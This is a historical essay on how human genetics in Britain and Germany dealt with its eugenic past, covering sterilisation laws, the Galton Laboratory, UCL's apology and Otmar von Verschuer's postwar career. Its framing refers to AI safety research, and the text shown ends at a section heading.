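# How scientific fields regained legitimacy after eugenics, and what this means for AI safety research

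## Eugenics, scientific legitimacy and the ways a field can respond

Eugenics is the programme of improving a human population by influencing who has children. It took shape in Victorian Britain, became law across much of North America and in the Nordic countries in the early twentieth century, and reached its most murderous form in Nazi Germany. It was also academically respectable. Human genetics, mental testing and demography (the statistical study of populations) all grew up partly inside the eugenics movement, with shared data and methods and often the same people. When the movement fell into disgrace, these fields needed another way to justify their place in universities and earn public trust. Critics of AI safety research, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, now argue that it inherits eugenic ideas too, so the older fields' experience is newly relevant.

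### From Galton's footnote to a movement

The English scientist Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, in a footnote that Karl Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* reprints. He wanted a short name for the "science of improving stock" and based it on the Greek *eugenes*, "good in stock". The science covered careful breeding and every other influence that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the rest, so its definition included a ranking of races from the start. In *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London, Galton (1904) defined it more mildly as the science of all influences "that improve the inborn qualities of a race".

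Galton had milder methods in mind than those that followed. In a letter that Pearson printed in the chapter *Eugenics as a Creed and the Last Decade of Galton's Life*, he conceded that people could not be mated "like cocks and hens". He hoped for slow improvement, with the "more valuable classes" having more children and the others fewer, and he admitted that nobody yet had good criteria for telling the classes apart. In *Essays in Eugenics*, Galton (1909) expected public opinion to be the main influence.

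Eugenicists came to distinguish "positive" eugenics, which meant encouraging births among people with supposedly good traits, from "negative" eugenics, which meant preventing births among everyone they thought defective. *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics* (Sear, 2021) recounts that Galton set up the first academic office for eugenic research at University College London in 1904, and that campaigners founded Britain's Eugenics Education Society in 1907. Conservatives could use eugenics to defend the social order, but it also appealed to reformers because it ranked people by supposed innate ability, which favoured the rising professional classes over the aristocracy. William Beveridge, an architect of the British welfare state, belonged to the society, and women made up about half its members in 1914. The United States had its own Eugenics Record Office at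 Cold Spring Harbor, New York, from 1910 to 1939, and eugenicists held three international congresses between 1912 and 1932.

### What governments did

Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907. Such laws were legally doubtful until 1927, when the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled "feebleminded". According to American Heritage, forced sterilisations nationwide rose from about 230 a year to almost 2,300, and 28 states had sterilisation laws by 1932. The Court has never overruled the decision.

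Counts of eugenic sterilisations in the United States differ. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) gives over 60,000 people in 32 states, and the Eugenics Archive's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* gives more than 60,000 in 33. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), in an item on Adam Cohen's history of the Buck case, put the figure at as many as 70,000. The two lower numbers cover operations under state statutes, but doctors also sterilised people without statutory authority. The historian Diane Paul (2016), in *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics*, cites the secret hysterectomies of poor Black women known as "Mississippi appendectomies". About 70,000 is a fair round number for the century, though it may well be low.

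Tabery and colleagues used the charts of one Utah state institution and a 1932 master's thesis to confirm 830 sterilisations between 1925 and 1974. Among those whose age was recorded, the largest group was 15 to 19, and one child was under ten. The team estimated from life tables that about 54 of the 830 were still alive in 2023.

Other countries followed the American example or developed similar laws independently. Some Canadian provinces and the Nordic countries sterilised people under such laws, and Sweden did so until 1975. Britain never passed one, and a sterilisation bill failed in Parliament in 1931. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article on the psychiatrist Franz Kallmann, Weimar officials in Germany drafted a sterilisation plan in 1932 that drew on the work of the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin. The Nazi government enacted its own law in July 1933. Lutz Kaelber, in *Mapping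 American Eugenics*, puts the number of compulsory sterilisations that followed at about 350,000, while The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities* gives 400,000. At its peak, the German programme sterilised 75 to 80 people a year per 100,000 residents, compared with 18 in Delaware at its own peak. The gap is large, though Kaelber remarks that it is smaller than one might expect between a dictatorship and a democratic state. The Nazi regime went on to murder millions of people.

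### Whether eugenics ended depends on what the word means

Scholars disagree about when eugenics ended because they define it differently. Robert Resta, a retired genetic counsellor, and Diane Paul describe this disagreement in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, a critique of the society's account of its own history. Some people use "eugenics" only for state control of reproduction. In that sense, it faded as the sterilisation laws fell out of use, mostly by the 1970s. Others include private, voluntary choices that parents make under the influence of social norms about health, intelligence and looks. In this broader sense, eugenics continued through marriage counselling and population control, and it may be present now whenever a clinic tests embryos. Resta and Paul do not endorse the broader definition, but they say that anyone who declares eugenics dead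 has already taken a side in this disagreement.

Sear openly takes the other side, defining eugenics as an ideology about populations in which powerful people judge which groups deserve to reproduce, immigrate or live. She objects to the term "liberal eugenics", which the philosopher Nicholas Agar introduced in 1998 for individual choices about genetic technology. She also objects to a 2021 paper by Veit and colleagues that called "everyone who considers pre-natal testing justifiable" a eugenicist. She argues that a label covering both a couple's decision about a pregnancy and the gas chambers is close to worthless.

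That seems right for individual couples. It also fits Galton, who coined the word and wanted to change a whole population by persuasion, so a definition that required state compulsion would exclude him. Other cases are harder to classify because the couple chose freely but the programme was sometimes judged by its effect on the population. Resta and Paul point out that until the 1980s, most studies of whether genetic counselling worked measured its effect on the number of disabled people born or on the decisions of the people counselled. Some people now use the word without focusing on reproduction. An essay in The Pharos (2026), a medical magazine, defines eugenic thinking as any ideology or policy that ranks the value of human lives by heritable traits, disability, race or social "fitness" and turns the ranking into regulated advantage or disadvantage. That definition would include a great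 deal of ordinary discrimination in law.

How historians define eugenics affects the history they write. In 1930 Paul Popenoe, an American eugenicist who later endorsed the Nazi sterilisation law, opened an institute in Los Angeles that offered marriage counselling. Historians in the 1960s and 1970s thought he was leaving eugenics behind. More recent historians, Paul reports, saw the institute as a continuation of his eugenics in a form that suited the times. They had some new evidence, but they had also stopped assuming that eugenics must be coercive and racist.

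### The story that the Nazis ended it

Most specialists no longer believe the common account that revulsion at Nazi crimes ended eugenics in the 1940s, at least in that simple form. The account still appears in public timelines and in the genetics society's report.

Sterilisation is the main reason to doubt the supposed decline of eugenics. Paul notes that most of the world's sterilisation laws date from the 1930s or later, after the decline is said to have begun. The Great Depression seems to have made legislators keener on sterilisation as a cheap way to cut the cost of institutions, although an earlier generation of historians thought it had discredited the idea that the poor were genetically inferior. Sterilisations continued in the United States after 1945 and, according to The Conversation, increased in some states during the 1950s and 1960s. In 1961 Utah's legislature responded to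 the collapse of the genetic argument by rewriting its law. Officials no longer had to show that a person would pass on a defect, only that he or she was unlikely "to perform properly the functions of parenthood". Sterilisations continued there for another thirteen years.

Leading scientists also continued to promote eugenic ideas. The geneticist Hermann Muller, a fierce critic of the class and race prejudice in American eugenics, used his 1949 presidential address to the genetics society to propose that the 3% of people carrying the most harmful mutations should voluntarily have no children. Resta and Paul list Francis Crick, Linus Pauling, Julian Huxley and Peter Medawar among those who argued for controlling reproduction, in some cases into the 1970s. The biologist and historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes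 a 1962 conference where nearly every delegate advocated some form of eugenics. Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, proposed a tax on children so that more "socially desirable" people would have them, and suggested that a government could put a sterilising drug in food and give the antidote to people licensed to have children. He later said he had spoken "playfully", but Cobb finds no sign of satire. Marc Klein, a French endocrinologist who had survived Auschwitz and seen the sterilisation experiments there, objected that such policies would reinforce social inequality, but nobody answered him. Reviewers in *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* praised the published proceedings.

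Still, the common account is right that eugenics lost its scientific standing around the middle of the century. Librarians using the Dewey Decimal system shelved it with biology from 1911 until the 1950s, then moved new books on it to history and the social sciences. Sear thinks the association with Nazism made open discussion much harder in universities and government. But geneticists had begun attacking eugenics well before the war. The biologist Raymond Pearl complained in 1927 of "a mingled mess of ill-grounded and uncritical sociology, economics, anthropology, and politics". The word lost its standing decades before the operations stopped, and many of the ideas survived, so a field could drop the vocabulary early without giving up much.

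### Legitimacy, stigma and boundary work

Legitimacy is the general acceptance that a field deserves its funding, its posts and its authority. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) notes that American taxpayers were then spending about $1 billion a year on basic research in universities, that courts called scientists as experts, and that schools employed people to teach scientific subjects, while astrologers received none of this. A field that loses legitimacy can lose all of these benefits, whatever the quality of its results.

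A field can lose legitimacy by association. In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "stigma" for any disgrace that spoils a person's identity in the eyes of others. *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) applies the idea to science. Eugenicists had spent decades labelling other people degenerate, but from the late 1930s eugenics itself became stigmatised, and then so did any research too closely associated with it. In 1961 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, whose own title was Galton Professor of Eugenics, complained that the "stigma of eugenics" handicapped work in human genetics. Stigma can also prevent unobjectionable research. Sear attributes the long separation between the social and biological sciences partly to fear of another round of eugenics, and recalls that as a doctoral student in biological anthropology she worked in a different building from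 the social anthropologists.

Scientists defend their standing through what Gieryn calls boundary work. They describe science in ways that put their own activity inside it and somebody else's outside. Ramsden, drawing on Gieryn's later writing, lists four forms:

- **Monopolisation** denies authority to competitors. After the Second World War, American demographers claimed the study of population for themselves and blamed its eugenic past on the biologists.
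- **Expulsion** shuts out people who call themselves scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists kept the phrenologist George Combe, who read character from the bumps on a skull, out of lecture halls and a university chair.
- **Expansion** carries scientific authority into territory that others hold. In the 1870s the physicist John Tyndall backed an experiment on whether national prayer reduced deaths in a hospital, a question that the clergy regarded as theirs.
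- **Protection of autonomy** keeps outsiders from controlling research. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued against restrictions on university publications by blaming leaks of military technology to the Soviet Union mainly on espionage and equipment sales.

None of this has to be dishonest. Tyndall called science practical when he compared it with religion and pure when he compared it with engineering, and Gieryn insists that it is both. Excluding people from science also doesn't always exclude their ideas. The Edinburgh scientists kept Combe out, but physiological psychology adopted some phrenological ideas. Similarly, statistical techniques that Galton, Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed remain in everyday use, although geneticists like to say that their field became scientific when it separated from the eugenicists.

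### Four responses, and how to tell them apart

A field with a disgraced past can respond in several ways, and it can combine them. *Institutional reform* means changing the methods, rules, membership, funding or research questions. *Rebranding* means changing the name or the public description, whether or not the work changes. Some eugenics societies took new names, for instance, and the reform eugenicists of the 1930s onward dropped open ranking by race and class and relied more on voluntary means, but kept the aim of a better population. *Continuity* means that the same people, funders, questions or aims remain despite a public break. Utah's 1961 law, for example, gave a new justification for the same operations. *Acknowledgement* is a public account of past wrongs by the body responsible, with or without an apology. Acknowledgement can come very late. Historians had documented the role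 of the genetics society's leaders for some thirty years before the society addressed it, and Resta and Paul found mistakes in the society's account. In 2023 Utah still had no official acknowledgement.

Announcements are poor evidence of how a field has responded, since reform and rebranding are announced in much the same way. The answers to five questions are better evidence. What changed in the work, as well as in the wording? Who stayed? Popenoe's career shows how much can depend on one person who moves between institutions. Who funded the work, and did they want the same things as before? Who objected, and did anyone with power answer? Nobody answered Klein in 1962. Did trust return, and among whom? A government agency may resume its grants within a few years, while a woman sterilised at sixteen in a state institution may have no reason to trust the profession again.

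## British human genetics and the Galton Laboratory in London

In 1921 William Bateson gave the Eugenics Education Society's annual Galton Lecture in London and explained why he had never joined the society. Bateson had coined the word "genetics" in 1905, and in 1919 he and Edith Rebecca Saunders had founded the Genetical Society, the professional body for British geneticists. The Eugenics Education Society had invited him because it wanted closer ties, but he told his hosts that the two groups would "work most effectively without organic connexion". He compared an alliance between pure and applied science to the mating of spiders, because "the fertilising partner is apt to be absorbed".

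Bateson was not opposing eugenics. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, point out that he praised the movement's aim in the same lecture, and that he had ended his 1909 textbook by predicting that societies would soon apply genetics to their own populations. He wanted to protect a young science from pressure to be useful, and he was content for others to apply it.

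After Bateson died in February 1926, the eugenicists tried again to win over geneticists. Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles and president of what was now the Eugenics Society, had begun drafting a bill to legalise the sterilisation of people he considered mentally unfit, and he needed geneticists to vouch for it. In February 1927 every member of the Genetical Society received a letter asking for support. Its five signatories, who included the statistician Ronald Fisher and the biologist Julian Huxley, already belonged to both societies. A month later the Eugenics Society's council elected four recruits from the Genetical Society as members, including Saunders, Bateson's co-founder. The bill still failed in 1931, by 167 votes to 89.

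The Genetical Society never endorsed eugenics, but its neutrality also kept it from opposing Nazi race science when a member asked it to. In 1934 a Nazi official's definition of a Jew implied that inheritance works by "blood percentages", and E. C. Richardson, a rabbit fancier, wanted the society to tell *The Times* that it does not. The president, J. B. S. Haldane, was a Marxist geneticist who attacked the class prejudice of British eugenics and the brutality of the American kind, though he never gave up hope of a better version. He agreed with Richardson privately but feared that a protest would split the society. At the annual meeting the members voted, by ten to five, against letting their committee comment on heredity in the press. Haldane (1938), who like Bateson worried about the reputation of genetics, later warned in *Heredity and Politics* that applying "our rather scanty knowledge"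 too early would discredit his branch of science.

### The Galton chair under Pearson and Fisher

University College London (UCL) housed genetics and eugenics in the same building. Galton never held an academic post there, but according to Sample Space (2021), a UCL statistics newsletter, he left the university his fortune in 1911 to pay for a professorship of eugenics. The statistician Karl Pearson held it until 1933 and ran the attached Galton Laboratory. In *The Groundwork of Eugenics* (1909), a summary of the laboratory's programme, Pearson insisted that scientists must measure the relative weight of nature and nurture rather than assume it, and then reported that "nature dominates nurture". In 1925 he founded *Annals of Eugenics*, subtitled *A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems*.

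Researchers at Pearson's laboratory could be severe critics of other eugenicists. In 1913 his colleague David Heron attacked the American Eugenics Record Office for treating mental defect as a simple Mendelian trait. According to Legacies of Eugenics' *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, he complained that such bad reasoning held back the true progress of eugenics. A scientist could therefore use sound methods and still belong to the movement.

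Fisher, who took over the chair in 1933, is the clearest example. He coined the statistical term "variance", developed the analysis of variance and argued for randomised experiments. He was also a eugenicist from his student days until his death. During the First World War, while he was a schoolteacher, the Eugenics Education Society paid him £100 a year and his weekly train fare for about a quarter of his working time. He wrote several early papers in its offices. One of them, published in 1918, showed that many Mendelian factors could together produce smooth variation in a trait such as height, and gave geneticists a way to divide that variation among its causes. The historian Bernard Norton called it a "stunning contribution to eugenics", because it attributed so little of the variation to the environment. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*,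 reply that the paper never mentions eugenics. Both are right, since Fisher drew the eugenic conclusion himself in a separate article a year later.

### Selection against a recessive condition

The science of the time provided an apparently decisive objection to sterilisation. Some conditions are recessive, which means that they appear only in people who inherit a faulty variant of a gene from both parents. People with a single copy are healthy carriers. If q is the variant's share of all copies of that gene in the population, and people choose partners without regard to the gene, a proportion q² have the condition and 2q(1 − q) are carriers.

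Now suppose that nobody with the condition has children. The remaining parents are the carriers and the people without the variant, who together make up (1 − q)(1 + q) of the population. Half the gene copies that carriers hold are faulty, so the variant's share in the next generation is q(1 − q) divided by (1 − q)(1 + q), which is q/(1 + q). Put the other way up, 1/q rises by exactly 1 in each generation. From a starting frequency q₀, the frequency after n generations is therefore

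qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n·q₀)

Take a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000. Here q₀ is 1/100, and after 100 generations q is 1/200. The condition then affects 1 person in 40,000, a quarter of the original rate, after something like 3,000 years of preventing every affected person from having a child. It takes so long because about one person in fifty is a healthy carrier, and affected people hold only 1% of the faulty copies. For commoner conditions the same formula is kinder to the eugenicist:

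| People affected at the start | Share of faulty copies that affected people hold | Fall in cases after one generation | Generations to reach a quarter of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 17.4% | 10 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5.5% | 10.1% | about 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.0% | 100 |

Reginald Punnett, Bateson's younger colleague at Cambridge, published calculations of this sort in 1917 with help from the mathematician G. H. Hardy. He assumed that "feeble-mindedness" was a recessive condition affecting 3 in 1,000 Americans, and calculated that reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations", or about 8,000 years, though the formula gives nearly 300 generations. Opponents of sterilisation eagerly quoted him.

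But Punnett was a committed eugenicist, and he concluded only that sterilising the feeble-minded was the wrong method. He wanted to identify carriers and restrict their reproduction too. Fisher objected to Punnett's pessimism about sterilisation. In a 1924 article, he first kept Punnett's assumptions and, starting from a rate of 1 in 100, calculated that the rate would fall by 17.4% after one generation and by over 40% after three. To a eugenicist that was a large saving in "public expenditure and personal misery", and it didn't much matter that the last cases would take millennia to disappear. Fisher then disputed the assumptions. He argued that feeble-minded people mostly married within the lowest social class. If two affected people have children, all the children are affected, so sterilisation would prevent more cases than it would under Punnett's assumption of random mating. Fisher also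 thought that several genes were probably involved.

The eugenicists knew about the hidden carriers and had answers, but those answers depended on very bad data. Fisher took his evidence on marriage from the American psychologist Henry Goddard, and later researchers found embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's family studies. Fisher's algebra was still sound for a common, strongly inherited trait, and the main dispute was over whether "feeble-mindedness" was such a trait.

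*Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) traces what happened to Fisher's 17% figure. The Eugenics Society handed out thousands of copies of his article, and in July 1930 its president called the figure "one of the chief weapons at our disposal". By October, Fisher was complaining that most of the campaign committee would be afraid to mention it. The most damaging objection came from doctors who worked in institutions. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist, said that only about one certified patient in twenty had a certified parent, so even compulsory sterilisation could cut the numbers by no more than 5%. The society removed the figure from the next edition of its pamphlet but kept campaigning. After its defeat in Parliament, it argued instead that poor people deserved the same access to sterilisation as the rich, and through the 1930s it helped some people get private operations.

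### What Penrose changed in the work

Lionel Penrose was a Quaker who had studied psychology, spent time in Vienna to learn from Freud, and then trained as a doctor. In 1931 he became research officer at an institution for mentally disabled people in Colchester, where he examined 1,280 patients for a survey published in 1938. *Reception of Lionel Penrose's Study on "Mental Deficiency" in 1930s Britain* (Mair, 2022) calls the survey hugely influential on the genetics of mental disorder. Penrose found a great variety of causes, genetic and environmental, where eugenicists had assumed one inherited weakness. "Feeble-mindedness" was a social category, with no single inherited cause that could be bred out.

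Penrose's work on Down syndrome made the same point. He showed that the chance of having a child with the condition rises with the mother's age. *Is routine prenatal screening and testing fundamentally incompatible with a commitment to reproductive choice?* counts this among the findings that undermined the more extreme eugenic claims. Because the risk rises for any mother as she ages, it does not single out a degenerate class of families.

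Penrose also used Fisher's methods to challenge Fisher's conclusions. Eugenicists had measured inheritance by how closely children resembled their parents or siblings. Penrose answered that siblings share a home as well as genes, so the purely genetic resemblance is probably smaller than the observed one. In 1949 he concluded that a slightly better environment could, within one generation, swamp any genetic effect of class differences in birth rates.

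Penrose became Galton Professor of Eugenics in 1945, two years after Fisher left. In his inaugural lecture, he guessed that about two in every three people carried at least one serious recessive defect (Penrose, 1946). He said this should make "the propagandist of popular eugenics" pause. His guess is a better reply to Punnett than the generation count, because a programme to restrict carriers would have had to restrict most of the population, which quite possibly included the eugenicists.

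Aylward and colleagues describe a shift in the laboratory's work under Penrose, from pedigrees and statistical surveys to experimental medical and biological studies. Geneticists came from several continents to train there. Penrose thought the practical purpose of genetics was to treat and prevent disease, and he held Saturday parties at UCL for his patients with Down syndrome. He also enjoyed provoking the Eugenics Society. In 1949 he told its members that if biological fitness means having descendants, "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory". Two years later the society's secretary, Carlos Blacker, wrote to Fisher that Penrose's pronouncements were "just about our most serious problem".

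### Eighteen years to change a title

The names took much longer to change than the research. Penrose disliked his title from the start and avoided the departmental letterhead, using paper headed "The Galton Laboratory" instead. He controlled the journal, so he changed its name first. It had already dropped Pearson's subtitle about racial problems under Fisher, and in 1954 *Annals of Eugenics* became *Annals of Human Genetics*. In an editorial note, Penrose presented the change as a formality, since the journal already published almost nothing except human genetics. He was blunter in a public lecture at UCL that March, when he asked why the university still kept the word "eugenics" above its doors.

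The chair was harder to rename because Galton's money came with it. The historian Joe Cain, in *Lionel Penrose on Eugenics and anti-Eugenics at UCL*, reports that Galton had specified the professor's title, and that the University of London's advisers believed changing it would breach the agreement and forfeit the gift. Officials also worried that breaking the agreement would make future donors hesitate. Penrose had the support of UCL's provost, and after Haldane left in 1957 he was also head of the department. He became Galton Professor of Human Genetics in 1963, two years before he retired. Cain dates the renaming of the department and laboratory to 1964, while Aylward and colleagues date the department's to 1963.

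The Galton Laboratory at UCL changed its work before its name, whereas fields that rebrand usually change the name first. It kept the eugenics name until 1963, after its research had moved away from eugenics. Galton's bequest continued to fund the professorship, which still carried his name.

Aylward and colleagues reject geneticists' common explanation that eugenics lost ground because better science defeated a pseudoscience. They argue that eugenicists absorbed new genetics whenever it suited them, as Fisher did with complex inheritance. In their view, Penrose's administrative work mattered as much as his papers because it deprived the movement of its most respectable academic home.

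### The university's inquiry and apology

In late 2018, after news that a private gathering called the London Conference on Intelligence had met at UCL, the university's president, Michael Arthur, appointed a sixteen-member inquiry into UCL's part in eugenics. The inquiry finished in February 2020 without agreeing on a report. Cain writes in *Review of UCL Eugenics Inquiry* that he was one of ten members who declined to support the version written by the chair, Iyiola Solanke, and wrote their own recommendations. Other accounts, including DCScience (2020), a blog critical of the report, put the number at nine.

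The dissenters did not oppose the inquiry's purpose. DCScience agreed with every recommendation from both groups but complained that the report stopped at the 1930s, neglected the science and left the conference uninvestigated. Cain objected mainly to the treatment of Penrose. He said Solanke cast suspicion on Penrose because of his job title and some grant records from the early 1960s, and left out the committee's own finding that institutional support for eugenics had ended under Penrose. Cain was a party to the dispute and had not yet been able to check the grant records in the archive, but Penrose's lectures, his patients and the Eugenics Society's alarm all support Cain's larger point. Blaming Penrose also makes it harder to learn how he ended that support.

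UCL soon removed the names. Solanke's report had argued that they made the university seem to condone eugenics and created an unwelcoming place for students and staff, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL to begin process of renaming buildings named after eugenicists*. LBC (2020) reported that on 19 June 2020 the Galton Lecture Theatre became Lecture Theatre 115, the Pearson Lecture Theatre became G22 and the Pearson Building became the North-West Wing. Cain (2020), in *UCL Removes Names For Racist Eugenicists Pearson and Galton*, said he had worked for this since 2014. He treated a building's name as an honour that a university can withdraw. A historian interviewed in Science Focus' *Science history* had once been undecided, because the names at least kept the two men in view. Students learn nothing about Galton from the name "Lecture Theatre 115", so the argument for removal is stronger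 when the university teaches the history elsewhere.

UCL formally apologised on 7 January 2021, fifty-eight years after the word "eugenics" was dropped from the Galton professor's title. *UCL makes formal apology for its history and legacy of eugenics* (The Boar, 2021) reports that the university expressed "deep regret" for developing, spreading and legitimising eugenics. It undertook to teach the subject more prominently and to improve conditions for disabled staff and students. It had already announced scholarships for the study of racism and a two-year research post on its links to eugenics. The pledge to disabled people matters most for trust, because eugenicists at UCL had spent decades treating disabled people as a problem to reduce.

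### The quarrel over Fisher

Fisher was losing honours in the same period. In 2020 the Society for the Study of Evolution took his name off an award, and his Cambridge college, Gonville and Caius, decided to remove a window commemorating him. Rothamsted, the agricultural research station where he had developed much of his statistics, also acted. Walter Bodmer and six colleagues, all trustees of the Fisher Memorial Trust, responded in *Heredity*, a journal Fisher had co-founded. Bodmer, a refugee from Nazi Germany, had been Fisher's student. They said they meant neither to defend nor to attack his views, but concluded that his eugenics did not outweigh his contributions to science and that nobody should dishonour him for it.

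Several facts support their defence. Fisher campaigned for voluntary sterilisation, his theory of social decline concerned classes within a nation and not races, and he supported Indian and Jewish colleagues throughout his career. The defence is weaker on consent. Fisher sat on a government committee that in 1934 recommended voluntary sterilisation for "mentally defective" people, and its safeguards allowed a parent or guardian to consent for a patient who could not.

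Bodmer and colleagues' defence of Fisher is weakest on the years after the war. Fisher wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked under the Nazis and had taught the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele. He wrote that the Nazi party had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock", especially by eliminating "manifest defectives", and that he would have supported such a movement too. Bodmer and colleagues argue that he can't have meant killing or compulsion, given his record in Britain, and they note that Richard Goldschmidt, a Jewish geneticist whom the Nazis had driven out, also vouched for Verschuer. But Germany had had a compulsory sterilisation law since 1933, and Fisher was praising the intentions of the people who passed it. When UNESCO drafted a statement on race in the early 1950s, he proposed saying that human groups "differ in their innate capacity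 for intellectual and emotional development". Penrose, consulted on the same text, called the idea of separate races "obsolete and superfluous".

The article caused enough anger that in February 2021 the Genetics Society (the Genetical Society's name since 2002) and the editors of *Heredity* commissioned an independent history. Three historians and a geneticist, Aylward and colleagues, published it in April 2026. They remark drily that decades of historical work on Fisher's eugenics are "not obvious" in the reference list of the 2021 defence. They also argue that, apart from the question of honours, Fisher is worth studying because his career contradicts the claim, popular among scientists after the war, that eugenics was the hobby of cranks.

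Aylward and colleagues are most critical of the society that hired them. In 1930 Redcliffe Salaman, the potato geneticist who later seconded Richardson's motion, complained in *The Times* that pure geneticists had held themselves "rather sternly aloof" from the Eugenics Society. He feared that eugenicists could now speak as though the whole profession agreed with them. Aylward and colleagues think he was right, and that a society as secure as today's has a duty to speak against the misuse of genetics. They are more forgiving of Haldane, who led the society when it was small and precarious. But the motion he was so wary of in 1934 asked only for permission to comment on the science of heredity, the one subject on which members could claim to be experts.

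## German human genetics after 1945

Six years after Penrose took over the chair of eugenics in London, the University of Münster gave the first German chair of human genetics to Otmar von Verschuer, who had served Nazi racial policy throughout the dictatorship and used blood from prisoners at Auschwitz. Other scientists from his old institute also returned to university or research posts. Their profession gave a public account of their actions only after most of them had died.

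### The institute in Berlin

The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, founded in 1911, ran many of Germany's leading research institutes. Its Institute for Anthropology, Human Heredity and Eugenics opened in Berlin in 1927 under the anthropologist Eugen Fischer. Verschuer, a physician, headed its department of human heredity and examined hundreds of pairs of twins to find out whether conditions such as tuberculosis, or traits such as criminality, were inherited. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, he was recommending the forced sterilisation of the "mentally and morally subnormal" as early as 1927. Fritz Lenz, a professor of racial hygiene (the usual German term for eugenics), headed another department.

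The institute profited considerably from Nazi race policy, according to *In the Realm of Opportunity*, a history of its wartime years. *After the Fall* (Weiss 2010), a study of Verschuer's career, describes what he did for the regime in return. He gave expert testimony to the court that decided sterilisation cases in Berlin, certified people's racial descent and trained SS doctors. From 1935 he ran a separate Institute for Hereditary Biology and Racial Hygiene in Frankfurt, where Josef Mengele took a doctorate under him. Verschuer succeeded Fischer in Berlin in 1942, and Mengele became a camp doctor at Auschwitz the following year.

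Two of Verschuer's projects then drew on Mengele's position. *Science and scholarship before and during the war*, a history by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, identifies them as a study of proteins and his colleague Karin Magnussen's study of eye colour. Both received public funding in late summer 1943. Mengele took blood from prisoners by force and sent it to Berlin. Historians still disagree about whether the protein project involved further experiments on prisoners.

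After the war, people argued mostly about how much Verschuer had known. One of his daughters later testified that she had overheard her parents talking with Mengele, and that her mother ran from the room saying everything was unimaginably terrible. Weiss did not publish this testimony until 2010.

### From "follower" to professor

In early 1945 Verschuer moved much of the institute's equipment and papers to his family estate, out of reach of the Soviet army. In May 1946 a Berlin newspaper reported his connection with Auschwitz, using information from Robert Havemann, a Communist chemist who had been in a concentration camp. A commission of nine scientists, including Havemann, examined the charges. They compared the passages Verschuer quoted in his own defence with other things he had published under the Nazis, and concluded that he was either a racial fanatic or a man who had "sacrificed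 his true scientific knowledge" to please those in power.

The denazification authorities were more lenient. In November 1946 they classed Verschuer as a "follower", one step short of exoneration, and fined him 600 marks. The state of Hesse then gave him 30,000 marks and a laboratory for tuberculosis research. Havemann protested to the Americans, and Hesse's culture minister, Erwin Stein, barred Verschuer from teaching and research. For the next two years Verschuer lived on what his wife earned by giving religious lessons.

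Verschuer's return began in September 1949, when four scientists met in Stuttgart to reassess his case. The biochemist Adolf Butenandt was a friend of Verschuer's, and Butenandt's assistant had helped to analyse the Auschwitz blood. Boris Rajewsky, the president of Frankfurt University, had joined the Nazi stormtroopers in 1933. The pharmacologist Wolfgang Heubner had attended conferences where doctors discussed experiments on prisoners at Dachau and Ravensbrück. Only the biologist Max Hartmann seems not to have compromised himself. Weiss argues that all four would look better if Verschuer turned out not to be a real Nazi. Three of them had directed institutes of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which had just become the Max Planck Society. Its leaders wanted to avoid both taking Verschuer back and causing a scandal, and a university post elsewhere would let them do so.

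The four accepted that Verschuer had received material from Auschwitz, but they dismissed as "implausible" the charge that Mengele had told him what the camp was. When they asked him about a 1941 text in which he had written of a "complete solution to the Jewish question", he said he had meant the phrase neutrally. They still disapproved of some of his statements, but wrote that his explanations made these easier to understand. They apparently did not look up the rest of his wartime writing, so they missed that he had used the same phrase in a Nazi propaganda publication in 1944.

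Frankfurt's medical faculty, which had wanted Verschuer all along, had also written to more than thirty foreign scientists about him, and twenty-one replied. The dean counted only three replies as negative. Penrose wrote in one short paragraph that he had always taken Verschuer for a strong supporter of racial theories that Penrose considered unscientific. Hermann Muller, himself a eugenicist, could not "conscientiously recommend him". The Swedish geneticist Gunnar Dahlberg thought him an ambitious opportunist. Most of the others praised his science and either said little about his politics or vouched for his character.

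Weiss attributes this generosity to the Cold War. In August 1948 the Soviet Union made the doctrine of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected Mendelian genetics, its official biology. Lysenko's followers called ordinary genetics fascist, so Western geneticists who drew attention to their German colleagues' crimes could seem to be helping him. Weiss concedes that the letters contain no direct evidence of this motive. A simpler explanation is that the referees apparently had not read Verschuer's publications from the Nazi years.

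Oscar Gans, a Jewish dermatologist who had been forced to emigrate in 1934, stopped the Frankfurt appointment. He had just accepted the university's invitation to return, and he made it known that he would take "necessary steps" if Verschuer became a professor. The university needed to keep Gans, so the dean withdrew the proposal, which the 1946 commission's report had failed to stop.

No one at Münster opposed Verschuer as Oscar Gans had. Fischer, by then retired, told an old friend who headed the search there that Verschuer, his former pupil, was available, and recommended his character. The dean assured the ministry that Verschuer had in no way compromised himself as a teacher. The ministry agreed to proceed without a CV or a list of publications, even though his publications were much of the evidence against him. Verschuer accepted the post in February 1951.

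### A new name for the old work

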